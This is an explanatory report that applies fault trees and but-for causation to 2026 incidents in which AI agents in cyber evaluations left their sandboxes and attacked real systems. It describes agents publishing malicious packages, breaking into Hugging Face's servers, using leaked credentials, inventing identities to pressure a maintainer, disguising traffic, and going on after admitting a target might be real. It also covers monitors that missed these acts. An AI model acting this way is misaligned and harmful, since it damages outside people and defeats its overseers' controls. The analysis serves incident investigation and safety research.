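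Suppose a factory has two cooling pumps, either of which can do the job alone, and one power supply that runs both. The cooling fails if the power fails OR if pump 1 AND pump 2 fail. A *minimal cut set* is a smallest combination of basic events that can produce the top event, and this tree has two: {power} and {pump 1, pump 2}. Losing the power and pump 1 would also stop the cooling, but that combination is not minimal because losing the power is enough by itself.

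If two events are independent, meaning that one does not change the chance of the other, the rules for combining their probabilities are

P(X and Y) = P(X) × P(Y)

P(X or Y) = 1 − (1 − P(X)) × (1 − P(Y)).

If each pump has a 10% chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If the power also has a 1% chance of failing, the chance that the cooling fails is 1 − 0.99 × 0.99, or about 2%.

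These rules give the wrong answer when events are linked. If one flood can knock out both pumps, the chance of losing both is higher than 1%, and the spare pump adds less protection than it seems to. Engineers call the flood a *common cause*.

PTC's *Fault Tree Analysis (FTA) Overview*, a software company's help page, distinguishes using fault trees qualitatively, to list the minimal cut sets, from using them quantitatively, to calculate probabilities. Someone investigating a past incident mostly needs the list, since the events have already happened. The probabilities matter more when the developer wants to know how much safer a repair will make the next test.

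### A tree for acting on an outside system

For the agent incidents, a useful top event is "the agent acts on a real outside system without permission". This is a fact about the world, and it holds even if the agent sincerely believed that it had permission. Three things have to be true together:

- **The agent acts on a real outside system without permission** (AND)
  - **A route exists** (OR)
    - Someone left it open.
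    - The agent opened it.
  - **The agent takes the route.**
  - **Nobody stops it in time.**

The tree has two minimal cut sets, {left open, taken, not stopped} and {opened by the agent, taken, not stopped}. An investigator can tell which one applies by asking whether an ordinary request would have gone through.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 5% chance that someone has left a route open, a 1% chance that the agent can open one, a 20% chance that the agent takes a route that exists, and a 50% chance that nobody stops it. The chance that a route exists is 1 − 0.95 × 0.99, or 5.95%. Multiplying by 0.2 and 0.5 gives about 0.6% for the top event. If engineers ensured that nobody left a route open, the figure would fall to 0.1%.

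### Mythos 5 and Hugging Face on the same tree

The tree separates the two incidents that people most often compare, Mythos 5's malicious package and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

| Event | Mythos 5 | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| **Left open** | Yes. The test machines had an internet connection that Anthropic and Irregular thought was absent. | No. The sandboxes had no direct internet access. |
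| **Opened by the agent** | No. | Yes. Agents used a previously unknown software flaw to reach a machine that was online. |
| **Taken** | The agent published a malicious package and entered a security company's database. | Agents broke into Hugging Face's production servers. |
| **Not stopped in time** | Nobody was watching the run. The package registry removed the package within an hour, after 15 systems had installed it. | OpenAI was not running its chain-of-thought monitors on these tests. Hugging Face shut the agents out after they had broken in. |

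The two cut sets share two events and differ in one. Checking that the network was sealed would have prevented the Mythos 5 incident, but it would have found nothing wrong with the direct connections at OpenAI. Someone watching the runs with the power to end them could have prevented either incident.

There was plenty of time to intervene. According to Anthropic's timeline, Mythos 5 was on the real internet by its 30th action and published the package at around its 1,400th. At OpenAI, the activity lasted five days and passed through several outside computers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). When Anthropic later tested its new live monitors on its own incidents, they reliably caught the behaviour. The filters that block dangerous cyber activity in its released model Claude Fable 5 would have stopped the three incidents it had studied in depth, but the tests in which they occurred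 ran without those filters.

Robinson (2026), who edits a publication on legal technology, also sorts the summer's incidents by the control that failed, and warns against reading them as one escape repeated four times. One of the four was not an intrusion. A US testing firm found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had fetched the answers to a security benchmark from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The network blocked most of the web but left GitHub reachable so that machines could maintain their software. On the tree, the route was left open, but the top event never happened because anyone could download the answers. An investigator would need a different tree for this case, with "the agent passes the test without doing the task" at the top.

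#### The way out and the way in

The table simplifies the Mythos 5 incident, because the agent had to leave the test environment and also get into somebody else's system, which may have had guards of its own. A fuller tree would split "a route exists" into a way out AND a way in. Each could have been left open or opened by the agent, which gives four minimal cut sets instead of two.

Mythos 5's way out was open, but its way in was guarded. The package registry had checks to block automated sign-ups, and the agent spent most of its run trying to get past them. The security company's database required credentials, and the agent used leaked ones. OpenAI's agents defeated guards on both the way out and the way in. Anthropic's July contrast between an "open path" and a novel vulnerability is therefore accurate only for the way out.

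Some guards were missing even on the way in. In the same report, Anthropic lists services that required no login among the weaknesses its models used. In those cases, the affected organisation had left the route open. The question "Was a guard missing or defeated?" may need separate answers for the developer's network and the victim's.

#### How far to develop each branch

Analysts decide where a fault tree stops, and that decision can influence the reader. The flaw that OpenAI's agents exploited mattered only because OpenAI had connected every sandbox to a shared service that was online. If the analyst adds that connection as a basic event, the tree for a defeated guard includes a human decision. For Mythos 5, the analyst could expand "left open" into a misunderstanding between two companies AND a failure to check the connection before the run. In Anthropic's January incident, "not stopped"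 would include the broken stop command, which was a harness bug.

The number of events in a fault tree doesn't measure how much the agent or the humans contributed to an accident. If an analyst splits the environment into nine events and leaves "the agent takes the route" as one, the tree will look like 90% human error. But when an AND gate joins the events, the accident requires all ten, including the agent's.

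### When the developer grants access on purpose

AISI's incident is harder to classify because the route the agent used had been left open intentionally. On the morning of 28 July 2026, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. Staff looked at the run and found that the agent had submitted malicious code to a public software project. They ended every run and isolated the machines within about an hour of the alert, but the activity had already been going on for three days.

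Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent. It researched the people who approve changes to the project, invented several identities, and used them to press one of those people to accept its code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. It also sent messages and files to real people, hoping that they or their AI coding tools would run what it had written.

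One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used the accounts.

The project's human reviewer refused the code. AISI identified no real-world harm but acknowledges that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were vigilant. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic considered the behaviour severe.

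In fault-tree analysis, a fault can occur even when nothing breaks. For example, a valve that opens as designed can contribute to an accident if it opens at the wrong moment. Analysts use a house-shaped symbol for an event that they expect in normal operation and can switch on or off in the tree. AISI had switched internet access on, so the way out was certain and the simple tree has just one minimal cut set, {taken, not stopped}. Only the agent's restraint or somebody noticing in time could have prevented the incident.

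AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone. It also was not monitoring the evaluation itself as it ran, so the alert came from general security monitoring.

A fault tree cannot settle whether an instruction that nobody thought necessary counts as a missing guard, because that depends on what AISI should have expected. On the tree, the instruction belongs under "the agent takes the route", which becomes "no instruction forbids it" AND "the agent does not hold back of its own accord". The investigator can check the first condition by reading the prompt, but the second depends on the model.

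There is less reason to include the faulty task prompt in the fault tree. The prompt made some agents believe that no permitted solution existed, but AISI found that agents in some runs behaved the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended. The faulty prompt was therefore not necessary for the behaviour, though it may have contributed in the runs that had it.

The choice of top event also determines whether this case counts as a near miss or an accident. If the top event is "malicious code enters the project", the case was a near miss, because the reviewer stopped the code in time. If it is "the agent acts on a real outside system without permission", the accident happened earlier, when the agent created its first false identity on the platform.

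AISI has since worked on two of the tree's three branches. It is introducing monitoring that can block an action as it happens, which addresses "nobody stops it in time". According to Anthropic, open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests, so "a route exists" is no longer certain from the start. Neither change relies on the agent's restraint. This is consistent with AISI's October follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026), which restated the principle that test environments must prevent harm however models behave.

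### Workarounds on ordinary websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes less dramatic behaviour. It covers both tests and the company's own use of Claude, and some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. In most of the cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic groups the actions into four categories, which fall in different places on the tree:

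- **Exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.** The agent opened the way in.
- **Submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.** If the site accepts forms from anyone, there was no technical guard to defeat, and only the agent's judgement could have prevented the submission.
- **Reaching data that a site had restricted to people with an access token or to those who paid.** A guard was in place, and the agent got past it.
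- **Getting around limits in its own tool for fetching web pages.** The agent defeated a guard in the harness, so this one belongs to the way out.

Three of the four categories therefore involve a defeated guard. Yet Anthropic found minimal real-world impact and considers the behaviour significantly less severe than the incidents it reported in July and September, where the way out was open. Classifying a guard as defeated rather than missing does not mean the incident was more severe. An agent can use an open connection and end up deleting a stranger's account, or it can circumvent a restriction and obtain only a document it should have paid for.

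Anthropic left out the organisations' names and many details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. This is reasonable, but it means an outsider can't redraw the fault trees. A "restriction" might have been a firm technical barrier or little more than a notice, and the two would support different conclusions about the agent.

Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access in its internal evaluations. That closes the route out of those tests, but it cannot be the general solution, because much of the work people give agents requires the web. For agents doing that work, the route is always open, as it was at AISI.

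### A component that searches

The simple probability rules suit pumps better than agents. An agent that finds one route closed may try another, which a pump doesn't do, so the agent's chance of finding an opening depends on how long it looks.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that each service an agent can reach has an independent 1% chance of containing a usable gap. For *n* services, the chance of at least one gap is

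1 − (1 − 0.01)ⁿ.

An agent that tries one service finds a gap 1% of the time. With 50 services the chance is about 39%, and with 200 it is about 87%. The chance rises only because the agent searches more services, each as secure as before.

Anthropic's internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 addresses after it lost its target. Even if only one address in 10,000 had a usable gap, so that a security team judging each machine separately would call every one of them safe, a scan of that size would find at least one gap about 59% of the time.

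The calculation assumes that the gaps are independent of one another. If all 200 services are copies of the same configuration, they are either all sound or all faulty, and trying every one is no better than trying the first. The true figure would then be 1%, not 87%. Agents can also raise the figure by learning from failed attempts to choose better targets, and by passing their discoveries on, as they did on OpenAI's message board and through the accounts that AISI's agents reused.

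Searching can also make a repair less effective than estimated. In the earlier example, closing every open route cut the risk from about 0.6% to 0.1%, assuming that the agent's chance of opening a route stayed at 1%. But an agent that finds nothing open may spend the time it saved looking for a weakness. If its chance of opening a route rises to 5%, the total risk rises to 0.5%. Something like this happened at OpenAI, where agents found a new way out within about two days of the company's repairs.

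The events "a route exists" and "the agent takes it" are not independent, since both become more likely when the agent is stuck and persistent. Anthropic addresses this common cause in its August guidance to outside testers. It asks them to confirm that every task is solvable, because agents often look for other ways to complete a challenge when the target is offline. It also asks them to have the model try to escape the sandbox under close supervision before the real test, at length if possible, since a test may run hundreds or thousands of times. Defenders can then close the gaps that the agent's persistence exposes.

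The third event, "nobody stops it in time", is also linked to the others. Anthropic ran its new offline monitors, which review a model's chain of thought afterwards, on the transcripts of its incidents. They would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning that overcame the agent's own doubts also led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated. Suppose an agent acts harmfully in 20% of runs and a monitor fails in 10%. If the two are independent, 2% of runs are harmful and go unnoticed. If the monitor fails only in runs where the agent has talked itself into acting harmfully, the figure is 10%.

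AISI's agent disguised its traffic to get around some of GitHub's network restrictions, which set off the alarm. Anthropic's agents already had an open way out, and the company did not notice they had used it until it searched its records. An agent may be easier to detect when it has to defeat a guard, but a handful of incidents is too few to establish a pattern.

### The box that logs cannot explain

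An investigator can confirm most of the tree from records that the agent did not write. Network settings show whether the connection was open before the run, access logs show what the agent did to an outside system, and alerts and staff messages show who could have intervened and when. The access logs also confirm that the agent took the route, but they would look the same whether or not it knew the target was off limits.

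The analyst could add another OR gate that splits "taken" into "taken believing it was allowed" and "taken knowing it was not". This is logically correct but doesn't help, because the network log is the same in both cases. Evidence to distinguish them has to come from the agent's reasoning and from experiments on the model.

Defeating a guard is some evidence of what an agent knew, because an agent that gets past a check has usually noticed it. Both Mythos 5 and OpenAI's agents defeated guards on the way in, and their fault trees are the same at that point. But some of OpenAI's agents had written that Hugging Face was outside what the user had authorised, while Mythos 5 wrote almost throughout that it was in a simulation. Getting past checks is the assignment in a capture-the-flag task, so an agent can notice every guard it defeats without realising that any of them belongs to someone outside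 the exercise.

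## Would it have happened anyway? Counterfactual tests

A fault tree shows which failures together were enough to cause an accident. To learn whether a particular failure was necessary, an investigator has to consider the same events without it. Lawyers call this the *but-for test*. The answer is usually an educated guess when the test is applied to people, but with an AI agent, a developer can return a copy of the model to the moment of decision, change one thing and see what it does.

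### Where the but-for test fails

The test works well when an agent has to get past several safeguards in sequence. Suppose the network should have been closed and the server behind it locked, but both were open. Restoring either safeguard would have prevented the intrusion, so the absence of each is a but-for cause.

The but-for test runs into trouble when safeguards cover separate routes. Suppose a sandbox has two connections to the internet, a direct one and one through a service for installing software. The firm meant to block both but forgot, and the agent left through the direct connection. If the firm had blocked only the direct connection, the agent would have left through the software service, and if it had blocked only the software service, the agent would have left just as it did. Each omission was enough by itself to let the agent out, so neither was necessary, and by the but-for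 test neither was a cause.

Agents that search for openings make this situation common. OpenAI's agents soon found another way out after the company closed one, so the flaw they used first was probably not a but-for cause of their getting out at some point that month. The test would also excuse almost every agent in the attack on Hugging Face, because about 700 took part and removing any one would probably have changed little.

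### Halpern and Pearl's repair

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed applying the but-for test while making assumptions about the other facts. In their original version, an investigator could suppose that the firm had blocked the software service. The outcome then depends on the direct connection, so leaving it open counts as a cause. Leaving the software service open counts as a cause by the same reasoning. But this freedom to change other facts also meant that the test counted some things as causes that most people would reject, and critics kept finding new examples.

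Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, tightened the rule. The investigator may hold other facts fixed, but only at the values they actually had. Let *M* be a causal model, which specifies how each variable depends on the others, and let *u* be the background conditions. Then *X* = *x* is an *actual cause* of an outcome *φ* if it meets three conditions:

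- **AC1.** *X* = *x* and *φ* both happened.
- **AC2.** There are an alternative value *x′* and a set of other variables *W*, with actual values *w*, such that (*M*, *u*) ⊨ [*X* ← *x′*, *W* ← *w*] ¬*φ*. In words, if *X* had been different and *W* had stayed as it was, the outcome would not have happened.
- **AC3.** No smaller part of *X* meets the first two conditions.

*X* can be one fact or several. If there are several, Halpern calls each one *part of a cause*. When *W* is empty, AC2 is the ordinary but-for test, so every but-for cause is also an actual cause.

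In the sandbox example, let *D* = 1 if the direct connection is open, *P* = 1 if the software service is open, and *E* = 1 if the agent gets out. Either opening is enough, so

*E* = max(*D*, *P*).

In the actual run, *D*, *P* and *E* are all 1. Changing *D* to 0 leaves *E* at max(0, 1) = 1, whether or not *P* is held at its actual value of 1. So *D* = 1 is not a cause by itself, and neither is *P* = 1. Changing both to 0 gives *E* = max(0, 0) = 0, so the cause is the pair. Each omission is part of that cause, so neither engineer can use the other's mistake as an excuse.

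We can improve on this answer by using the network log, which records which connection the agent used. Let *U* = 1 if the agent leaves by the direct connection, which it tries first, and *V* = 1 if it leaves by the software service. Then *U* = *D*, *V* = 1 only if *P* = 1 and *U* = 0, and *E* = max(*U*, *V*). In the actual run, *U* = 1 and *V* = 0. If we hold *V* at 0 and change *D* to 0, *E* becomes 0. The open direct connection is now a cause by itself, and the open software service is no longer part of a cause, because the agent never used it. In Halpern's own example, two children throw rocks at a bottle. The rock that arrives first causes the bottle to shatter, although the other would have shattered it a moment later.

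This correctly describes what happened but is a poor guide to what needs fixing, because an engineer who fixed only "the cause" would leave the software service open for the next run.

Halpern's example of an election fits the 700 agents better. If a candidate wins by 17 votes to 2, no single vote decided the result, but any eight of the 17 together form a cause, since switching eight would have reversed it. Each winning voter is therefore part of a cause, and so is an agent that joined a crowd of attackers.

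Other definitions count different things as causes. Under the legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test, a cause is a necessary element of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the result, so each open connection counts as a separate cause. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) gives conditions under which a version of that test agrees with the earlier Halpern-Pearl definition. An incident report that names a cause should therefore state which test the cause passed.

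### Returning a copy to the moment of decision

*Resampling* means restarting a model from a chosen point in a transcript, often after an edit, and doing so many times. Nearly everything the model has to go on is the text of the run so far, so a copy that receives the same text is in almost the same position as the original. The effect of an edit is the difference between two rates:

effect = P(harmful action | edited transcript) − P(harmful action | original transcript).

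The investigator needs many samples because models choose their words partly at random, so the same starting point can lead to different actions. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that studying a single chain of thought is inadequate for this reason. They took four reasoning models that had blackmailed someone in a test and resampled 100 continuations from each sentence of the models' reasoning. Sentences about self-preservation had almost no effect on whether the model went on to blackmail, even though self-preservation looks like the obvious motive. Sentences in which the model wrote out a plan had a larger effect.

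When Macar and colleagues deleted a sentence, the model often wrote the same idea again a few lines later, so they had to keep resampling until it stopped appearing. They also compared ways of adding an idea, such as a doubt about the plan. Handwritten sentences had almost no effect, while sentences the model itself might have written at that point sometimes eliminated the blackmail. If a handwritten edit changes nothing, the model may have ignored a sentence that didn't fit.

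Resampling also has the same problem as the case of the two open connections. If an agent has two reasons to attack and either would be enough, removing one does not change the outcome, and the investigator may wrongly conclude that the removed reason had no influence. *Thought Anchors* (2025), an earlier study of which reasoning steps matter, acknowledges that its analyses do not fully handle steps with several independent sufficient causes.

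Anthropic resampled three of its four incidents, all but the January one. It mostly edited the outputs that the agent received or the messages from its user. Some tests covered only the next turn. In longer ones, a Claude model invented the responses to the agent's commands, so nothing reached a real system. Another model then graded whether the agent had taken the harmful action. Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than the rates themselves, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient will err the same way in every condition.

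### Opus 4.7 and the missing prohibition

Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. Anthropic replayed the run with three additions: a domain registration record showing that the company had existed for years, a banner in the company's system saying that access was not permitted, and a note in the user's turn prohibiting access.

| Addition to the transcript | Only read pages or data | Changed data, scanned or tried to bypass a login | Total |
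|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% | 69% |
| Registration record | 50.0% | 16.7% | 67% |
| Banner | 20.8% | 2.1% | 23% |
| Operator's note | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These percentages are all multiples of 1/48, which suggests 48 samples per condition. At that sample size, the margin of error on a rate near 70% is about 13 percentage points, so the registration record made no detectable difference. Anthropic had expected this, because Opus 4.7 already accepted that the company was real. The effects of the banner and the note were far larger than the margin of error.

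The figures also give a minimum for how often the missing prohibition mattered. If there were 48 samples, 33 acted against the company without the banner and 11 with it. Even if all 11 would have acted in either case, the other 22 would not have acted with the banner present. A prohibition of that kind would therefore have prevented at least two-thirds of the actions, and the operator's note practically all of them.

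This is good evidence that the test environment failed, since nobody had told the agent what was out of scope. It doesn't show that a line in the original prompt would have worked as well as the note. Opus 4.7 reached the real company after about 1,800 actions, and by then the original prompt would have been far back in its context.

### Mythos 5 and the reminder that wore off

Claude Mythos 5 had written almost throughout that the internet it could reach was simulated. If that belief explained its conduct, evidence against the belief should have changed what it did. To test this, Anthropic went back to action 58, when the model was still exploring, and action 67, when it was about to commit to publishing a malicious package. Anthropic added technical details, such as security certificates, that made the surroundings look more real or more fake, then sampled five turns.

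At action 67, the share of samples in which the model said the internet might be real rose from about 11% to 88% when it saw signs that it was real. But its behaviour hardly changed. It acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of samples whichever evidence it saw, and at action 58 the rate stayed between roughly 74% and 89%. In one sample, it noted that it might be looking at the real package index and wrote "proceeding regardless".

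Macar and colleagues' warning about ignored edits applies less here, because the model plainly noticed the new evidence and changed what it said. Its stated belief in a simulation was therefore not a but-for cause of most of these actions, at least in the sense that seriously doubting it would not have stopped them.

When Anthropic added a blunter line, stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of samples it looked for a simulated way to do so. The edit changed the evidence about both whether the host was real and whether the model was allowed to target it, so we can't tell which of them mattered. Mythos 5 may have been willing to act on any remaining chance that the target was fake, and stopped only when none was left. It may also have stopped because a line saying that a host is not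 part of the practice range implies that the host is out of bounds.

In a separate test of permission, Anthropic added a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read. The figure fell to 55% when the model had worked for one turn after the reminder, 45% after two turns and 40% after three. It never stopped without a reminder. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and found the same pattern in the other two incidents it resampled.

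The result complicates Anthropic's July suggestion that a clear statement of scope in the prompt would probably have kept Claude off the internet. Claude would have read that statement before committing to a plan, which should help, but the statement would have been dozens of turns old by action 67. Anthropic inserted its reminders into a run already heading for the attack, so the test doesn't show how the whole run would have gone with the statement in the prompt.

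#### AISI's version of the test

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment that AISI ran on its own incident, in which Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. When the full record of a long run no longer fits in the model's context window, a harness summarises it. AISI made such a summary just before the model submitted its code, edited it, and let the model continue from there for up to 50 turns with simulated tools.

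The model continued the attack in every sample even after Järviniemi and colleagues removed wording that might have prompted it, such as the original summary's use of "personas" for real people. They used neutral words in every version, then added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the project's maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With all 16, the model still continued in all 25 samples. It usually stopped when they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", but it still attacked in three of 25 samples.

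Three in 25 is 12%, but with so few samples the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. The order was also in the summary, while Järviniemi and colleagues point out that limits on scope would normally come from the system prompt or the user, and a model may give those more weight. Still, the pattern matches Anthropic's tests, in which Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 both responded much more to a prohibition than to moderate evidence that their targets were real.

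### The research model that stopped once

The internal research model seemed to behave best in July, because it recognised a real company's name and ended its attack. When Anthropic returned copies of the model to that moment and let each take up to ten more actions, only 5.5% of them backed off.

Recognising the company did matter. When Anthropic replaced the company's name with an invented one, no copy stopped. Anthropic also tried writing the first sentence of the model's reasoning. Every copy stopped when that sentence said the situation was real, and none stopped when it said the situation was simulated. With a neutral sentence, 14% stopped. This is the fairer baseline because it shows the effect of merely interfering with the model's reasoning, and the increase from 14% to 100% is still large. Mythos 5 continued after admitting that its target might be real, whereas this model always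 stopped once its reasoning contained a firm statement that the situation was real.

Even a low stopping rate might have ended the attack before long. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each stretch of ten actions, it would have stopped within 200 actions about 68% of the time. But if whatever kept it going in one stretch also kept it going in the next, it could have continued indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

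The offer of a penalty-free exit is more useful to someone designing a harness. Copies of the model that got the offer just after finding their target dead always took it. When the offer came later, while the model was debating whether the internet was real, only 40% took it within ten turns. The missing exit was a but-for cause of nearly everything that followed, and it mattered that the exit was offered early.

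Anthropic also replayed the debate. In 75% of replays, the model wrongly concluded that the internet was simulated, so the original conclusion was not a one-off. When it saw only unambiguous evidence of a real internet, it never attacked the real systems, but it always began searching for another target that might be simulated. Such a run can still end in an intrusion if the model later mistakes a real system for a simulated one.

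### Would a comparable operator have done the same?

The psychologist James Reason, who studied accidents in organisations, recommended a *substitution test* before anyone blames a worker. Investigators imagine someone with similar training in the worker's place. If the replacement would probably have made the same choice, the situation explains the choice, and punishing the worker will not prevent the next accident.

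Investigators can test what another AI agent would have done by putting it in the same situation. Anthropic placed nine models at the same decision points and sampled one turn from each. The table gives the approximate share of samples in which a model did not go ahead.

| Model | Mythos 5's run | Research model's run | Opus 4.7's run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model from the incident | 23% | near 0% | 17% |
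| Opus 4.8 | 80% | 22–27% | 47–49% |
| Opus 5 | 100% | near 0% | 47–49% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 85% | 75% | 82% |

Mythos 5 clearly fails the substitution test, because every other model held back more than half the time at the same decision point. Opus 4.7 does somewhat better, because most of the other models also went ahead in the majority of samples, which suggests that the situation was a strong trap. The oddest result came from the research model's run, where Opus 5, one of the newest models, went ahead almost every time, while two older models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, held back about 85% of the time. No single ranking of the models from careless to careful fits all three runs.

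The comparison is unfair to the original models in one respect, because investigators chose transcripts in which those models had behaved badly and picked the moments just before the bad behavior. A model will tend to look worse than others at a point selected for its own failure. The other models, however, had to continue a run full of another model's reasoning, and one turn gave them little time to change course.

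Passing Reason's test is also only a limited excuse. The test relies on ordinary competent workers to set the standard, but models from one company share much of their training, so if they all attack, they may all have the same fault. Comparing models from different companies helps a little. Järviniemi and colleagues ran ten models from Anthropic and OpenAI from the same point in AISI's incident, 225 times each, and 42% of all the runs continued the attack. Opus 5.5 never did, so the situation clearly led many models to continue but did not make continuing unavoidable.

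### Starting from the beginning

Replays leave the earlier misconduct in the transcript, and the model may continue because it has already begun. To avoid this, Anthropic built three scenarios that start afresh, with an AI auditor simulating the surrounding world. The first is a capture-the-flag task whose only solution is out of scope, and Anthropic counted the runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or planting a malicious package. In the second, agents doing ordinary technical work cannot finish without probing or crossing a sandbox boundary. The third is a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face.

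| Model | Severe harm in the capture-the-flag task | Attempted sandbox escape | Attack on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

The capture-the-flag rates come from 150 runs, so they do not depend on one selected transcript. Mythos 5's rate is far from those of the other models, which supports the conclusion drawn from the replays. Mythos 5 does not stand out in the sandbox scenario. Anthropic describes it as the model most likely to try to escape, but in the company's own figures Sonnet 4.6 tried more often.

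These percentages are poor estimates of how often the models would do harm in real work, because the auditor was trying to draw out bad behaviour and the task was impossible by design. The models' actions were also easier to excuse than in the incidents. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model treated something about its surroundings as fake, and unlike in the incidents, it was correct. In 76% of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it treated the whole environment as a simulation. In the rest, it treated the infrastructure as real but the people as bots or actors.

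Järviniemi and colleagues built a larger test of 100 simulated cyber exercises and counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of 500 runs. The rate was 32% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 8% for Opus 4.8, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. GPT-6 Astra's figure is especially hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs the model wrote that its tools' results were fabricated.

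The two teams agree that Mythos 5 was the worst of the models they tested for this kind of attack. Their rates for the newer models differ widely, at about 30% in Anthropic's test and 1% or less in AISI's. Part of the gap arises because creating a fake identity was enough to count in Anthropic's test but not in AISI's headline figure. The rate in real runs was different again, at 21%, based on the nine in 43 that Anthropic reported for Mythos 5 at AISI.

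Newer models may also look better because they recognise the test. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, while the more recent Anthropic models did so much more often. The researchers cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better conduct and how much from recognising the test. When Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 held back, they mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. Mythos 5 failed to attack mainly because something practical got in the way, so its 60% attack rate might have been higher in an easier environment.

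### Two but-for causes of one incident

By these tests, three changes would probably have prevented the Opus 4.7 intrusion. A closed network would have made the attack impossible. An operator's note prohibiting access cut the rate from 69% to zero. Replacing Opus 4.7 with Mythos 5.1 at the moment of decision reduced the share of samples that went ahead from about 83% to 18%. The harness and the model's disposition can therefore both be but-for causes of the same incident.

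Nobody can divide the blame between the network and the model by percentages. Closing the network would have removed all of the risk, and changing the model would have removed more than three-quarters of it, so the shares add up to more than 175%.

A model's disposition is worth listing in an incident report, even though any tool is a but-for cause of what it does, because training can change a model's behaviour while the environment stays the same. In the Hugging Face simulation, the version of Opus 4.8 trained to reward hack attacked in 38% of runs, and the ordinary version in none. Anthropic also took a half-trained version of Mythos 5 and continued its training with more exercises in respecting boundaries. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, that version averaged about 2.8 and the released one about 4.1. The score measures reasoning, not attacks, but this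 comparison is cleaner than one between separate models because the two versions share a starting point.

The but-for test also admits too many causes. The company's website passes the test, because Opus 4.7 could not have attacked the company without it. Halpern's 2008 paper deals with this by combining the theory of causes with a theory of *defaults*, meaning what normally happens or ought to happen. Companies normally have websites, so nobody names the website as the cause. A practice network that is open when it should be closed departs from the default, and so does an agent that deletes a stranger's account. AISI likewise counts alignment failures among the contributing causes of its own incident.

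The same logic gives the opposite result for runs in which nothing goes wrong. Halpern describes a bodyguard who puts an antidote in a cup that an assassin has decided not to poison. The antidote did not save the victim by itself, because the victim would have lived without it. If an agent shows restraint on a sealed network, either the restraint or the seal would have been enough to prevent an intrusion, so neither passes the but-for test. The lack of an intrusion is therefore weak evidence of the agent's restraint. Anthropic's tests before release had never included a cyber exercise with mixed signs of whether it was real and no solution within its scope, so they gave little warning of what Mythos 5 would do in one.

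### One event and a general tendency

Philosophers distinguish claims about a particular event, such as "smoking gave this man cancer", from general claims, such as "smoking causes cancer". Halpern's definition concerns particular events. Replays from a point in a transcript come close to testing claims of that kind, while fresh simulations measure a tendency, or *propensity*.

An investigator can go wrong by inferring a model's tendency from one event, or what happened in one event from the tendency. The research model did stop its attack, and an incident report has to say so, but 94.5% of its copies did not stop at that point, so that one run is a bad guide to what the model tends to do. Conversely, a driver who usually speeds may have been within the limit on the day of the crash. Mythos 5's 82% makes it more likely that its tendency contributed to a given intrusion, but the figure can't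 show what happened in a run where the prompt was also faulty or the target had vanished.

The answer for a single event also depends on where the replay begins. At action 67 of Mythos 5's run, the model has already read about the missing package and is about to commit to its plan. A replay from there tests what could still have stopped it, but not whether it would have formed the plan under a better prompt. To test that, Anthropic would have had to rerun the exercise many times from the first action with one line of the prompt changed. An incident report that gives a resampling rate should state the starting point, the edit, the number of turns and the number of samples, because changing any of them can change whether a factor appears to be a cause.

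## What the agent knew, and whether it tried to hide or stop

Rerunning an agent can show what would have stopped it, but not what it believed when it went ahead. To learn what it believed, an investigator can read what the agent wrote while it worked, interrupt copies of it with questions, and examine its internal activity. The agent's conduct may also help, especially if it tried to hide what it did or tried to stop. All of this evidence is indirect. Anthropic reports that its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief, and about how much to trust a model's account of its reasoning.

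### Written reasoning as testimony

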